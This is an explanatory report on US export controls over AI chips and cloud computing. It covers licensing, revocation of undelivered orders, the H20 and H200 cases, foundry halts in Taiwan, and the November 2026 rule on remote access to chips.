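# Export controls on AI chips and cloud computing after the sale

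## How an AI chip sale proceeds, and what licensing decides beforehand

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of certain goods, software and technology to foreign buyers, usually for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit who can obtain AI chips, also called AI accelerators. These are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers items with both civil and military uses.

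BIS ordinarily controls exports through licences, which it grants or refuses before the goods leave. But an AI chip works for years afterwards, and its owner can resell it, move it across a border or rent its computing power to a customer on another continent. Governments have begun to look for post-sale controls, meaning measures that affect chips or computing power after the parties have signed the contract, whether or not the seller has delivered. How much governments can do depends on how far the sale has gone. A hypothetical order illustrates the stages. A Malaysian-owned data-centre company in Malaysia wants several thousand GPUs that an American firm designs and a Taiwanese factory makes.

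### Contract and deposit

The company signs a purchase agreement with the chip designer or with a firm that builds the chips into servers. When supply is short, it may also pay a deposit to hold its place in the queue. Many of the chips have not been made yet, and the manufacturer holds any that have.

Contract law governs what the buyer and seller owe each other. The EAR have little bearing at this stage, because signing a contract does not ship anything. BIS's *Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, together with some less tangible acts such as releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. The two sides can therefore sign a binding contract, and the buyer can pay, before any official has reviewed the transaction. A careful seller makes delivery conditional on a licence and specifies in the contract who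 keeps the deposit if BIS refuses.

### The licence

The exporter applies for the license when chips are shipped from the United States, and the reexporter applies when they are shipped between two foreign countries. The application describes the chips, their quantity, the company that will receive them, the end user and the intended use. BIS reviews applications, and under a 1995 executive order the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review any of them and recommend approval, refusal or conditions. Disputes between departments can go up through interagency committees as far as the President.

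Whether an order needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Classification comes first. BIS gives each controlled item a number on its control list; 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 the computers that contain them. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the main chip category depends on two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has a TPP of about 15,800. Performance density relates TPP to the chip's area.

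The next test is where the chips are going. Until November 2026, BIS required a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, by Legal 500's count. BIS's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. The Malaysian company's order now needs a licence because of its destination alone. It would not need one if the buyer had an American parent and the seller met certain reporting requirements.

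A sale can need a licence because of who the end user is, wherever the end user is located. Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. China here includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules name Macau alongside the group. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that sales to a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, need a licence even for a site elsewhere. BIS introduced that requirement on 17 November 2023. If a Chinese group had owned the Malaysian buyer, the order would have needed a licence from that date, three years before BIS restricted Malaysia itself. BIS also keeps lists of named companies, of which the Entity List is the best known.

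The remaining trigger for a licence requirement is end use. BIS's *Control Policy*, the part of the EAR on end users and end uses, prohibits supplying items for certain purposes, including weapons programmes. In its guidance for exporters, BIS warns that the user or the use may create a licence requirement even where the destination does not, and it extends this warning to in-country transfers. These controls depend heavily on what the seller knows, which under the EAR includes what the seller has reason to know.

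An export that requires a licence may still be approved. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of case, ranging from a presumption of approval, through case-by-case review, to a presumption of denial. For the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Legal 500 reports a presumption of approval for most advanced GPUs, and no licence requirement if BIS has already approved the recipient and every end user by name. From October 2024 BIS could also approve a foreign data centre in advance as a "validated end user", but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed that option.

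Approval can also depend on conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips for users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The applicant must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from those customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, so a seller that ships 400,000 chips at home could ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples there. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

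Some of these conditions concern what happens after delivery. The recipient has to screen its own customers and limit their access to rented computing power, and the applicant has to list remote users with links to eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. Advance licensing is limited here because the seller is certifying the buyer's conduct, most of which has yet to happen. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what applicants certify, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but officials have to decide on the license before most of that conduct can be checked.

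### Manufacture, and why US rules reach Taiwan

While the licence is pending, or afterwards, the foundry in Taiwan makes the chips on silicon wafers. A packaging company then joins them to memory and tests them. While Taiwanese companies hold the chips, Taiwan's laws apply. The EAR also apply under the foreign direct product rule, even if the chips have never been in the United States.

The rule extends US jurisdiction to items that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two tests for advanced computing, one on the product and one on the destination. To meet the product test, an item must be of a controlled type, such as a 3A090 chip. It must also be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a plant that is a direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. It is enough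 for a "major component" of the plant to be such a product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine on a Taiwanese production line can therefore bring every advanced chip made on that line under American rules, if the machine derives from the listed technology.

BIS considers almost all advanced chips subject to US export controls. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the bureau has said there is a high probability that all chips meeting the 3A090 limits, including Huawei's, were designed or produced with US software, technology or equipment.

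The destination test in the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing has broadened over time. In the November 2024 version, the rule covered chips bound for countries in several groups of concern, or for companies anywhere with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. BIS widened the scope in January 2025 as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced (Faegre Drinker, 2025). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that BIS kept the wider scope when it formally rescinded that scheme in November 2026, so the rule now applies to destinations worldwide. Even when a chip is subject to the EAR, the exporter still has to determine whether its class, destination, user and use call for a licence.

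Manufacturers also have duties at this stage. In January 2025, BIS began presuming that certain advanced logic chips belong to the controlled class (BIS, 2026). To ship them more freely, a foundry or packager must overcome this presumption, for instance by showing that BIS has approved the chip's designer. The rule is meant to stop restricted companies from ordering AI chips through unfamiliar design houses. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that do not already have approval.

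The place of manufacture also affects how the January 2026 China policy applies, because case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. If the seller ships an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, the presumption of denial still applies. To qualify for case-by-case review, the chip has to pass through the United States first, where the laboratory can test it.

### Shipment

A carrier now has the chips. Depending on the delivery terms, ownership may pass to the buyer at the factory gate, at the port or on arrival. Whoever owns the chips usually bears the risk of their loss. The Malaysian company's order flies from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur without passing through the United States. Under the EAR this is a reexport, which the regulation (as copied in CustomsMobile's *Reexport*) defines as an actual shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. BIS also calls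 such shipments "exports from abroad."

Transit is the last stage at which officials can stop goods without asking the buyer for anything. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a named item, customer or use now needs a licence. BIS (2008) proposed clarifying that a company that receives such a notice may not proceed with a shipment already on its way, and the bureau adopted the change that November in *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008). But when BIS changes a rule for everyone, it often adds a savings clause, which lets shipments already under way finish under the old terms. In November 2026 it gave qualifying shipments 30 days. BIS can also withdraw a licence it has already granted, if the goods have not yet been delivered.

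### Installation, use and rental

Once the servers are in the data centre, the buyer holds them and Malaysian law governs the building, the property and the people who work there, but the EAR still apply to the chips. The most important concept from here on is the transfer (in-country), which BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country, so the chips need not move. If the owner sells a rack to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm, or puts it to a restricted use itself, a new licence requirement can arise even though the original sale was lawful.

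Use by the owner is harder to follow than shipment, since no customs officer sees it. BIS can still apply General Prohibition 10, which, as Gibson Dunn describes it, forbids dealings in an item when the party knows that a violation of the EAR has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it, with no limit of time or place. In 2022 BIS listed 73 aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation and warned that refuelling or repairing them could fall under the prohibition. It has been more cautious with AI data centres. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reports that the bureau's May 2026 guidance did not, until further notice, require data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them.

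In the last stage the owner rents computing capacity to customers, who send data and programs over a network and receive results while the operator keeps the chips. This remote access was until recently the large gap in the controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships the user no commodity, software or technology. Chinese companies that needed a licence to buy an advanced chip could rent one abroad, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that they could do so in Southeast Asia, among other places.

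The gap was always partial. In May 2025 BIS warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that it was helping train a model for a D:5 or Macau company and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. The November 2026 rule covers rental above a set volume. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under this rule, chips already installed can need authorisation when their use changes.

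### What "sold" and "state-linked" mean

People use "sold" for any of these stages. A company may announce a sale when the buyer signs, its finance department may count the sale when the money arrives, and accountants generally record revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer. A minister who has promised national computing capacity may count only chips that are running. An official who proposes to "stop a sale" to the Malaysian company could mean refusing a licence for chips that nobody has made, turning back a shipment, or telling a foreign operator to change how it uses chips it already owns. These acts differ greatly in law and in cost, so it matters which one a proposal concerns.

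"State-linked" is also a loose term. Here it covers a buyer that a government owns, finances or directs, or for which a government has negotiated the purchase. One example is Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched in 2025. A private company can also count as state-linked when it buys under an agreement between governments, such as the US-UAE AI partnership announced in May 2025.

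The chip rules depend mainly on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on whether the company is linked to a state. A private firm with a Chinese parent therefore needs a licence everywhere, while ownership by a friendly state does not create that requirement. State links matter more after the sale, when a decision against one customer can become a dispute between two governments.

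### Control before and after the sale

| | Before the sale | Signed but undelivered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips | The seller or manufacturer, if they exist | The manufacturer, seller or carrier | The buyer or operator, while renters use them remotely |
| What the government knows | What the applicant declares | The same, plus anything learned since | Little, unless the operator reports or someone inspects |
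| Who must act | The applicant, who must wait for approval | BIS, which must tell the seller to stop | The operator, often outside the United States |
| What officials can still undo | The whole transaction | Delivery, but not money already spent | Future use, resale and servicing, but not computation already done |
| Who bears the loss | The seller, who loses an order | Seller or buyer, as the contract provides | Mainly the buyer and its customers |

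The disagreement over post-sale control is largely about how far along this table a government should go. Some officials think the state may withdraw a licence until the chips are delivered. Others want control to continue in the data centre. BIS (2026) justifies the remote-access rule as a way to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Its announcement attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

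Advocates of a more forceful approach would use continued supply as leverage over buyers and their governments. This is already partly official policy. BIS warns countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule to expect consequences, which could include import restrictions and new licence requirements. Exporters and data-centre operators answer that governments should honour contracts concluded under the old rules. Their lawyers also dispute the law, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". Buyer governments worry that they may build public services and industries on computing power that another state can cut off.

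## The case for revocable licences: stopping, delaying and reclassifying undelivered chips

An export licence from BIS is permission for a particular transaction, and the government can withdraw it. Officials who want to keep control until delivery therefore argue that a company contracting to sell chips it has not yet shipped accepts the risk that the permission will change, just as it accepts the risk that the customer will go bankrupt. The argument has support in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

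Revocable licences also have a practical advantage, because officials may learn between the licence and the last delivery that the buyer resells chips or works for a foreign army. They can then order the seller to stop any remaining deliveries, and the seller usually has a reason to comply because it has American business to protect. Once the chips are delivered, officials depend on the buyer's cooperation.

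This reasoning is most convincing where BIS granted a licence. The Malaysian data-centre company needed none until 19 November 2026, so if it ordered its GPUs that summer, BIS had no licence to revoke. BIS can still stop such an order, but only by creating a new requirement, and the company can fairly reply that it had not broken any existing condition.

### Revoking or suspending a licence

BIS's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* allows the bureau to revise, suspend or revoke any export or reexport licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It may stop a shipment at any stage. If the goods are already in transit, it may order them returned or unloaded at any port of call. Because BIS can revise or revoke a licence in part, it could cut a licence for 50,000 chips to 10,000, or withdraw permission for one of several end users.

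Until March 2011, the regulation allowed BIS to revoke a licence only when it knew that someone had violated the EAR or was about to. BIS deleted that condition, explaining in the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) that it might also need to prevent licensed exports in which the United States "may subsequently have an interest, including a foreign policy interest". BIS called the change a clarification and put it into effect without public comment, on the ground that it concerned a military and foreign affairs function. But exporters lost the assurance that a licence was safe as long as everyone obeyed the rules. The eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* also allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain controlled goods without applying for a licence.

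BIS used the power on a large scale in May 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say*, the bureau sent letters suspending and revoking existing licences for a range of goods bound for China, including chip-design software and civil aviation parts. One source expected the letters to affect billions of dollars' worth of aerospace items. Clients soon asked trade lawyers how the letters affected purchase contracts they had already signed. In early July, after Washington and Beijing agreed on a trade framework, the main suppliers of the design software announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on them.

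### The is-informed letter and the H20

An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without first changing the published rules. It takes effect immediately, and competitors and buyers may not know about it until the recipient makes it public. The best-documented case involves Nvidia's H20, a chip the company designed for China to fall below the limits BIS set in October 2023.

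On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China or any other D:5 country, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely. In a regulatory filing, Nvidia (2025) told investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

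The letter arrived while demand for the H20 was growing. Nellis of Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been increasing their orders to run cheap models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. When Nvidia (2025) published its quarterly results on 28 May, the charge had fallen to $4.5 billion, partly because the company could reuse some materials. That was still about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue for the quarter.

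Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and TipRanks' *Nvidia reports Q1 adjusted EPS ex H20 charge impact 96c* (2025) quotes the company as saying it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. The letter therefore stopped about a third of the H20 sales Nvidia would otherwise have made in those three months. Adding the $2.5 billion to the $4.5 billion charge would be a mistake, because the charge is mainly what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on making H20s, and the $2.5 billion is what customers would have paid for some of them.

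The government then reversed itself. Nvidia announced on 14 July that officials had assured it they would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to negotiations with China over rare-earth magnets. In August the Commerce Department began issuing the licences under a deal in which Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in July and very few in the next, although it sold some of the stranded stock elsewhere.

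The H20 case supports the officials' claim about speed, since one letter halted billions of dollars' worth of shipments within days. It gives less support to their claim that revocation serves security. Officials defended the reversal by arguing that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but both points had been equally true in April. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) describes the government's increasing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy during this period. A buyer who sees a licence withdrawn and restored as trade talks change has reason for some doubt about the stated security concern, even when it is real.

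### Adding the buyer to a list

BIS can also act against the customer. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled items to a company on the Entity List, and BIS generally reviews applications with a presumption of denial, as Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule* (2025) explains. In October 2023, BIS listed 13 entities involved in developing AI chips. It also restricted foundries everywhere from sending chips to listed parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A Chinese designer with an order in production in Taiwan could therefore lose access to chips it designed itself.

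A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. In September 2025, BIS responded by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. Exporters would have had to investigate the ownership of every customer, and BIS could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. Within weeks, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of an extension.

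Entity List designations also have a diplomatic use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce named them among its possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule.

### Changing the threshold

A buyer that has done nothing wrong can still lose an order if BIS changes the technical criteria for controlled chips. The October 2022 rules defined those chips partly by interconnect speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, and Chinese companies ordered them in large quantities. A year later BIS replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which brought both chips under control. BIS also created what Mondaq's 2023 account calls a "grey zone" of chips below the new limit. Sellers could ship these only after notifying the bureau, which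 might restrict them later.

The new rules were to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply the licence requirement to its main data-centre chips immediately. Customers with open orders lost more than three weeks in which they had expected to take delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, citing press reports, warned clients in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) to expect further updates at least once a year. Anyone whose deliveries stretched over several quarters would have had to plan for the rules to change before the last chips arrived.

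A known weakness of thresholds is that companies design chips to fall just under them, as with the A800 after the A100 and the H20 after the H800. Officials see this as a reason to keep the power to change thresholds after orders come in. The companies answer that they built what the government had told them they could sell. In the H20's case, BIS closed the gap by letter and then reversed the decision, so neither side has much of a precedent.

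### A new destination requirement: the five countries

The November 2026 rule combined several of these tools. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect when it was published three days later. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries also covers transfers within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

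BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers the effect on American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. A Malaysian company's order may therefore depend partly on the conduct of the Malaysian government. Sellers that rely on the exemption for American-owned buyers must report each month on the parties, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date.

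Relief for open orders was narrow. A&O Shearman explains that the 30-day savings clause covered only shipments already en route on the publication date, which had to arrive by 19 December. The Malaysian company's GPUs could land without a licence if they left Taipei on 18 November, but they needed one if they were still in the warehouse on the 20th, even if the company had paid in full and built the hall to house them. BIS released the text three days before it took effect, so a seller with available air freight could have used that time to ship finished chips, but not those still in production.

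Some buyers gave up orders at once. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* cites a report in The Information that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The operator had not yet installed the chips, and Moonshot had expected to use them from 2027. The rule's separate provisions on data centres that serve Chinese customers also affected the deal, so it is unclear how much the new destination requirement contributed to the cancellation.

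### The foundry halts

The quickest effects appeared in chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Advanced logic chips are presumed to be controlled AI chips. Before November, a foundry or packaging company could overcome that presumption by examining a Chinese customer's design and confirming that its performance fell below the limits, and then ship the chips without an individual licence. BIS removed that option for chips from designers in China and many other countries. The same chips that could leave the factory without an individual licence on 18 November now needed one.

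The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which relays that report, adds that the suspensions included smartphone chips. An industry insider expected the US authorities to approve the licences but thought the process could significantly delay manufacturing. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun, though the Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had suspended deliveries to either.

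Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. (A smaller number generally means a denser and faster chip, and most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre processes or better.) Affected customers could still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, as long as their chips needed neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with applicable regulations and that it did not comment on rumours.

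The halts may have spread well beyond China. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held shipments to non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. The account is third-hand and TSMC has not confirmed it, but it fits the way the presumption works, since the 16-nanometre generation is about ten years old and is used in televisions and cars as well as phones. Designers can escape the presumption by obtaining approved status, for which BIS had set a deadline of 31 December 2026. The approved list contains Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Realtek but no mainland Chinese company.

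Officials have a reasonable case for the change. A separate Reuters source said that some Chinese AI-chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until 19 November, which suggests that the old checks let through chips of the kind BIS wanted to stop. But the new presumption also covers a great many harmless products, and some of the chips it covers are made for a single customer. A seller that loses a Malaysian customer for standard Nvidia GPUs can probably find another buyer, especially when supply is short, but nobody else can use a processor designed for a Xiaomi phone.

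### Delay

BIS can also delay an order without refusing it. Under BIS's *Part 750*, officials should generally decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the clock stops in some cases, such as while BIS waits for information from the applicant. In early 2025 the bureau began pausing new applications during a policy review, and Export Compliance Daily reported that it was still holding many of those for China at the end of May. An Nvidia spokesperson later said that the review and licensing of its sales to China had taken more than half a year.

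Delay suits officials who have not yet decided, and they can end it quietly. It can be worse than a refusal for the buyer, who does not know whether to wait or order something else. A refusal at least gives the applicant a decision to appeal.

Delay also matters when BIS replaces a standing permission with individual licences. In August 2025, the Commerce Department withdrew, with effect from the following year, the authorisations that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send American chipmaking equipment to their plants in China. The department said it would license the companies to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. Liu (2025) reported in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* that analysts worried the licences would not come quickly enough. Chip plants need constant adjustment and spare parts, and Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants supplied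 15 per cent of the world's NAND memory and 10 per cent of its DRAM. At the end of December, BIS granted the companies annual licences instead. These may be a more transparent form of revocability, since the holder knows when the permission will lapse and can plan for it.

### Licences for 879,000 chips

In November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used an authority in ECRA to publish normally confidential records of licences that officials might want to revoke. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved nearly 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Four well-known companies accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips.

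| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, again from June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Briefly in February 2026, again from June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Briefly in February 2026, again from June 2026 |

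Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told reporters that the approvals raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. Nvidia's spokesperson pointed to strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS refused or left undecided most of what the companies asked for, so it was not approving every application. But it approved Tencent's full request more than a year after the Pentagon had listed the company. The Pentagon had also named the other three in February, before withdrawing that version of the list, so its officials had already formed a view of them while BIS was still granting licences.

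The Pentagon's list directly affects companies that want to do business with the Defense Department, but it does not itself affect export licences. BIS would have to act separately, and § 750.8 would let it revoke the licences of all four companies, reduce the quantities or add conditions. Because of the change it made in 2011, BIS would not need to show that any of them had broken a rule.

This depends on how many chips remain undelivered, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the number shipped is unclear. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate. It booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, enough for about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. It booked less in the previous quarter, when China first allowed the sales. Even allowing for AMD's sales and errors in the assumed price, most of the approved chips had probably not reached China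 by the end of October.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, then told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with US approval. For now, this has the same effect as revoking the licences, but Nvidia could resume shipments while they remain valid, and BIS licences normally last four years. If officials now regard these approvals as mistakes, revoking them would cause unusually little disruption because the main supplier has already stopped shipping. They cannot use § 750.8 to act on chips that have already arrived.

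### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast has also proposed taking part of this decision away from BIS. His AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before issuing a licence, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review it. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution.

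The bill would cancel licences already granted for the covered chips and halt new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for AI chip exports. Under § 750.8, BIS may act on a single buyer or shipment, whereas the bill would end all existing licences for these chips at once, whatever BIS had concluded about the customer. This would presumably block delivery of the unshipped part of the 879,000 chips. The bill would have no comparable effect on chips that buyers already hold.

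The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. To become law, it would still have to pass the full House and the Senate, and the President would have to sign it or Congress override his veto. Even if it became law, the President could veto a resolution that blocked a sale his own administration had approved.

### Revocation in Europe and Taiwan

Other governments can withdraw export permissions too, but most have to give more explanation than BIS does. In the European Union, national authorities license exports of goods with both civil and military uses. Under Article 16 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, the authority that granted a licence may annul, suspend, modify or revoke it, and must tell the other member states and the European Commission when it does. National administrative law governs the procedure and the holder's right to challenge the decision. The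 Dutch government has used this power against shipments of chipmaking machines to China.

EU law also lets a member state briefly hold goods that are leaving through its territory under a valid licence from another member state. It may do so when it suspects that the issuing authority lacked relevant information or that circumstances have materially changed. It must then consult the issuing authority and release the goods if that authority upholds the licence. The delay gives officials time to act on late information.

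Taiwan's law matters more for AI chips because so many of them are made there. The government requires permits for exports of what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Under Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can revoke a lawful permit only on certain grounds, such as a legal provision that allows revocation, a right reserved in the permit, a condition the holder failed to meet, or a change in the facts or the law that would make the permit harmful to the public interest. The agency must act within two years after the ground arises. If it revokes because circumstances have changed or to prevent serious public harm, it must in principle compensate a holder who reasonably relied on the permit. Taiwan could probably stop a licensed shipment for foreign policy reasons, but it would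 have to name the ground and might have to pay compensation. BIS could stop the same shipment under the EAR without notice, provided that the Taiwanese exporter obeyed.

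## The case for control after delivery: the November 2026 remote-access rule

Revoking a licence works only before the chips are delivered. Officials who want control to continue after delivery point out that a company can get most of the benefit of an AI chip without owning one. An engineer in Shanghai can train the same model on GPUs in Malaysia as on GPUs in the next room. If the United States refuses to sell 1,000 chips to a Chinese company, but a Malaysian operator lawfully buys 1,000 identical chips and rents them to that company, the refusal changes little except what the company pays.

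### Renting what they may not buy

In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Pak (2026) that companies in Southeast Asia could buy advanced GPUs legally and then rent them to Chinese firms. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this trade to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of America's most advanced AI chips. It adds that some of those chips probably went on to China. Import figures don't distinguish chips that stayed in the region from chips that moved on, so they can't be used to measure how much of the increase came from rental.

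The case that made the issue urgent involves both remote access and suspected diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed told news organisations its business was legitimate and lawful. Diverting the chips without a licence would have been illegal under any version of the rules, but the rule's supporters object that the advice BIS had published generally allowed companies to rent them out.

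John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule on the day BIS released it. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, and said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Representative Michael Lawler had made a similar argument for his Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access. He told Congress that existing controls covered physical exports but left China free to reach American technology through the cloud. The House passed his bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS described its aim more modestly, as bringing protections on remote access into line with controls on physical shipment.

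Moolenaar's wording goes further than the government's policy. BIS had recently licensed the sale of nearly 879,000 chips to Chinese firms, and the November rule treats rental similarly, requiring a licence above a certain volume and leaving officials to judge each application. A supporter of both policies could say that the aim is to make Chinese companies seek permission, whether they buy or rent. Because this falls short of a ban, the rule's value depends on which applications BIS approves.

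Unlike a buyer, a renter cannot take the chips apart or resell them, and the operator can end the service. This can help the supporters' case, because the chips stay with a company that usually wants to buy the next generation of American hardware and so has a reason to obey. That company may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive and sign one a year later. An official deciding at the time of shipment cannot know this in advance, so supporters want a control that applies when the use changes.

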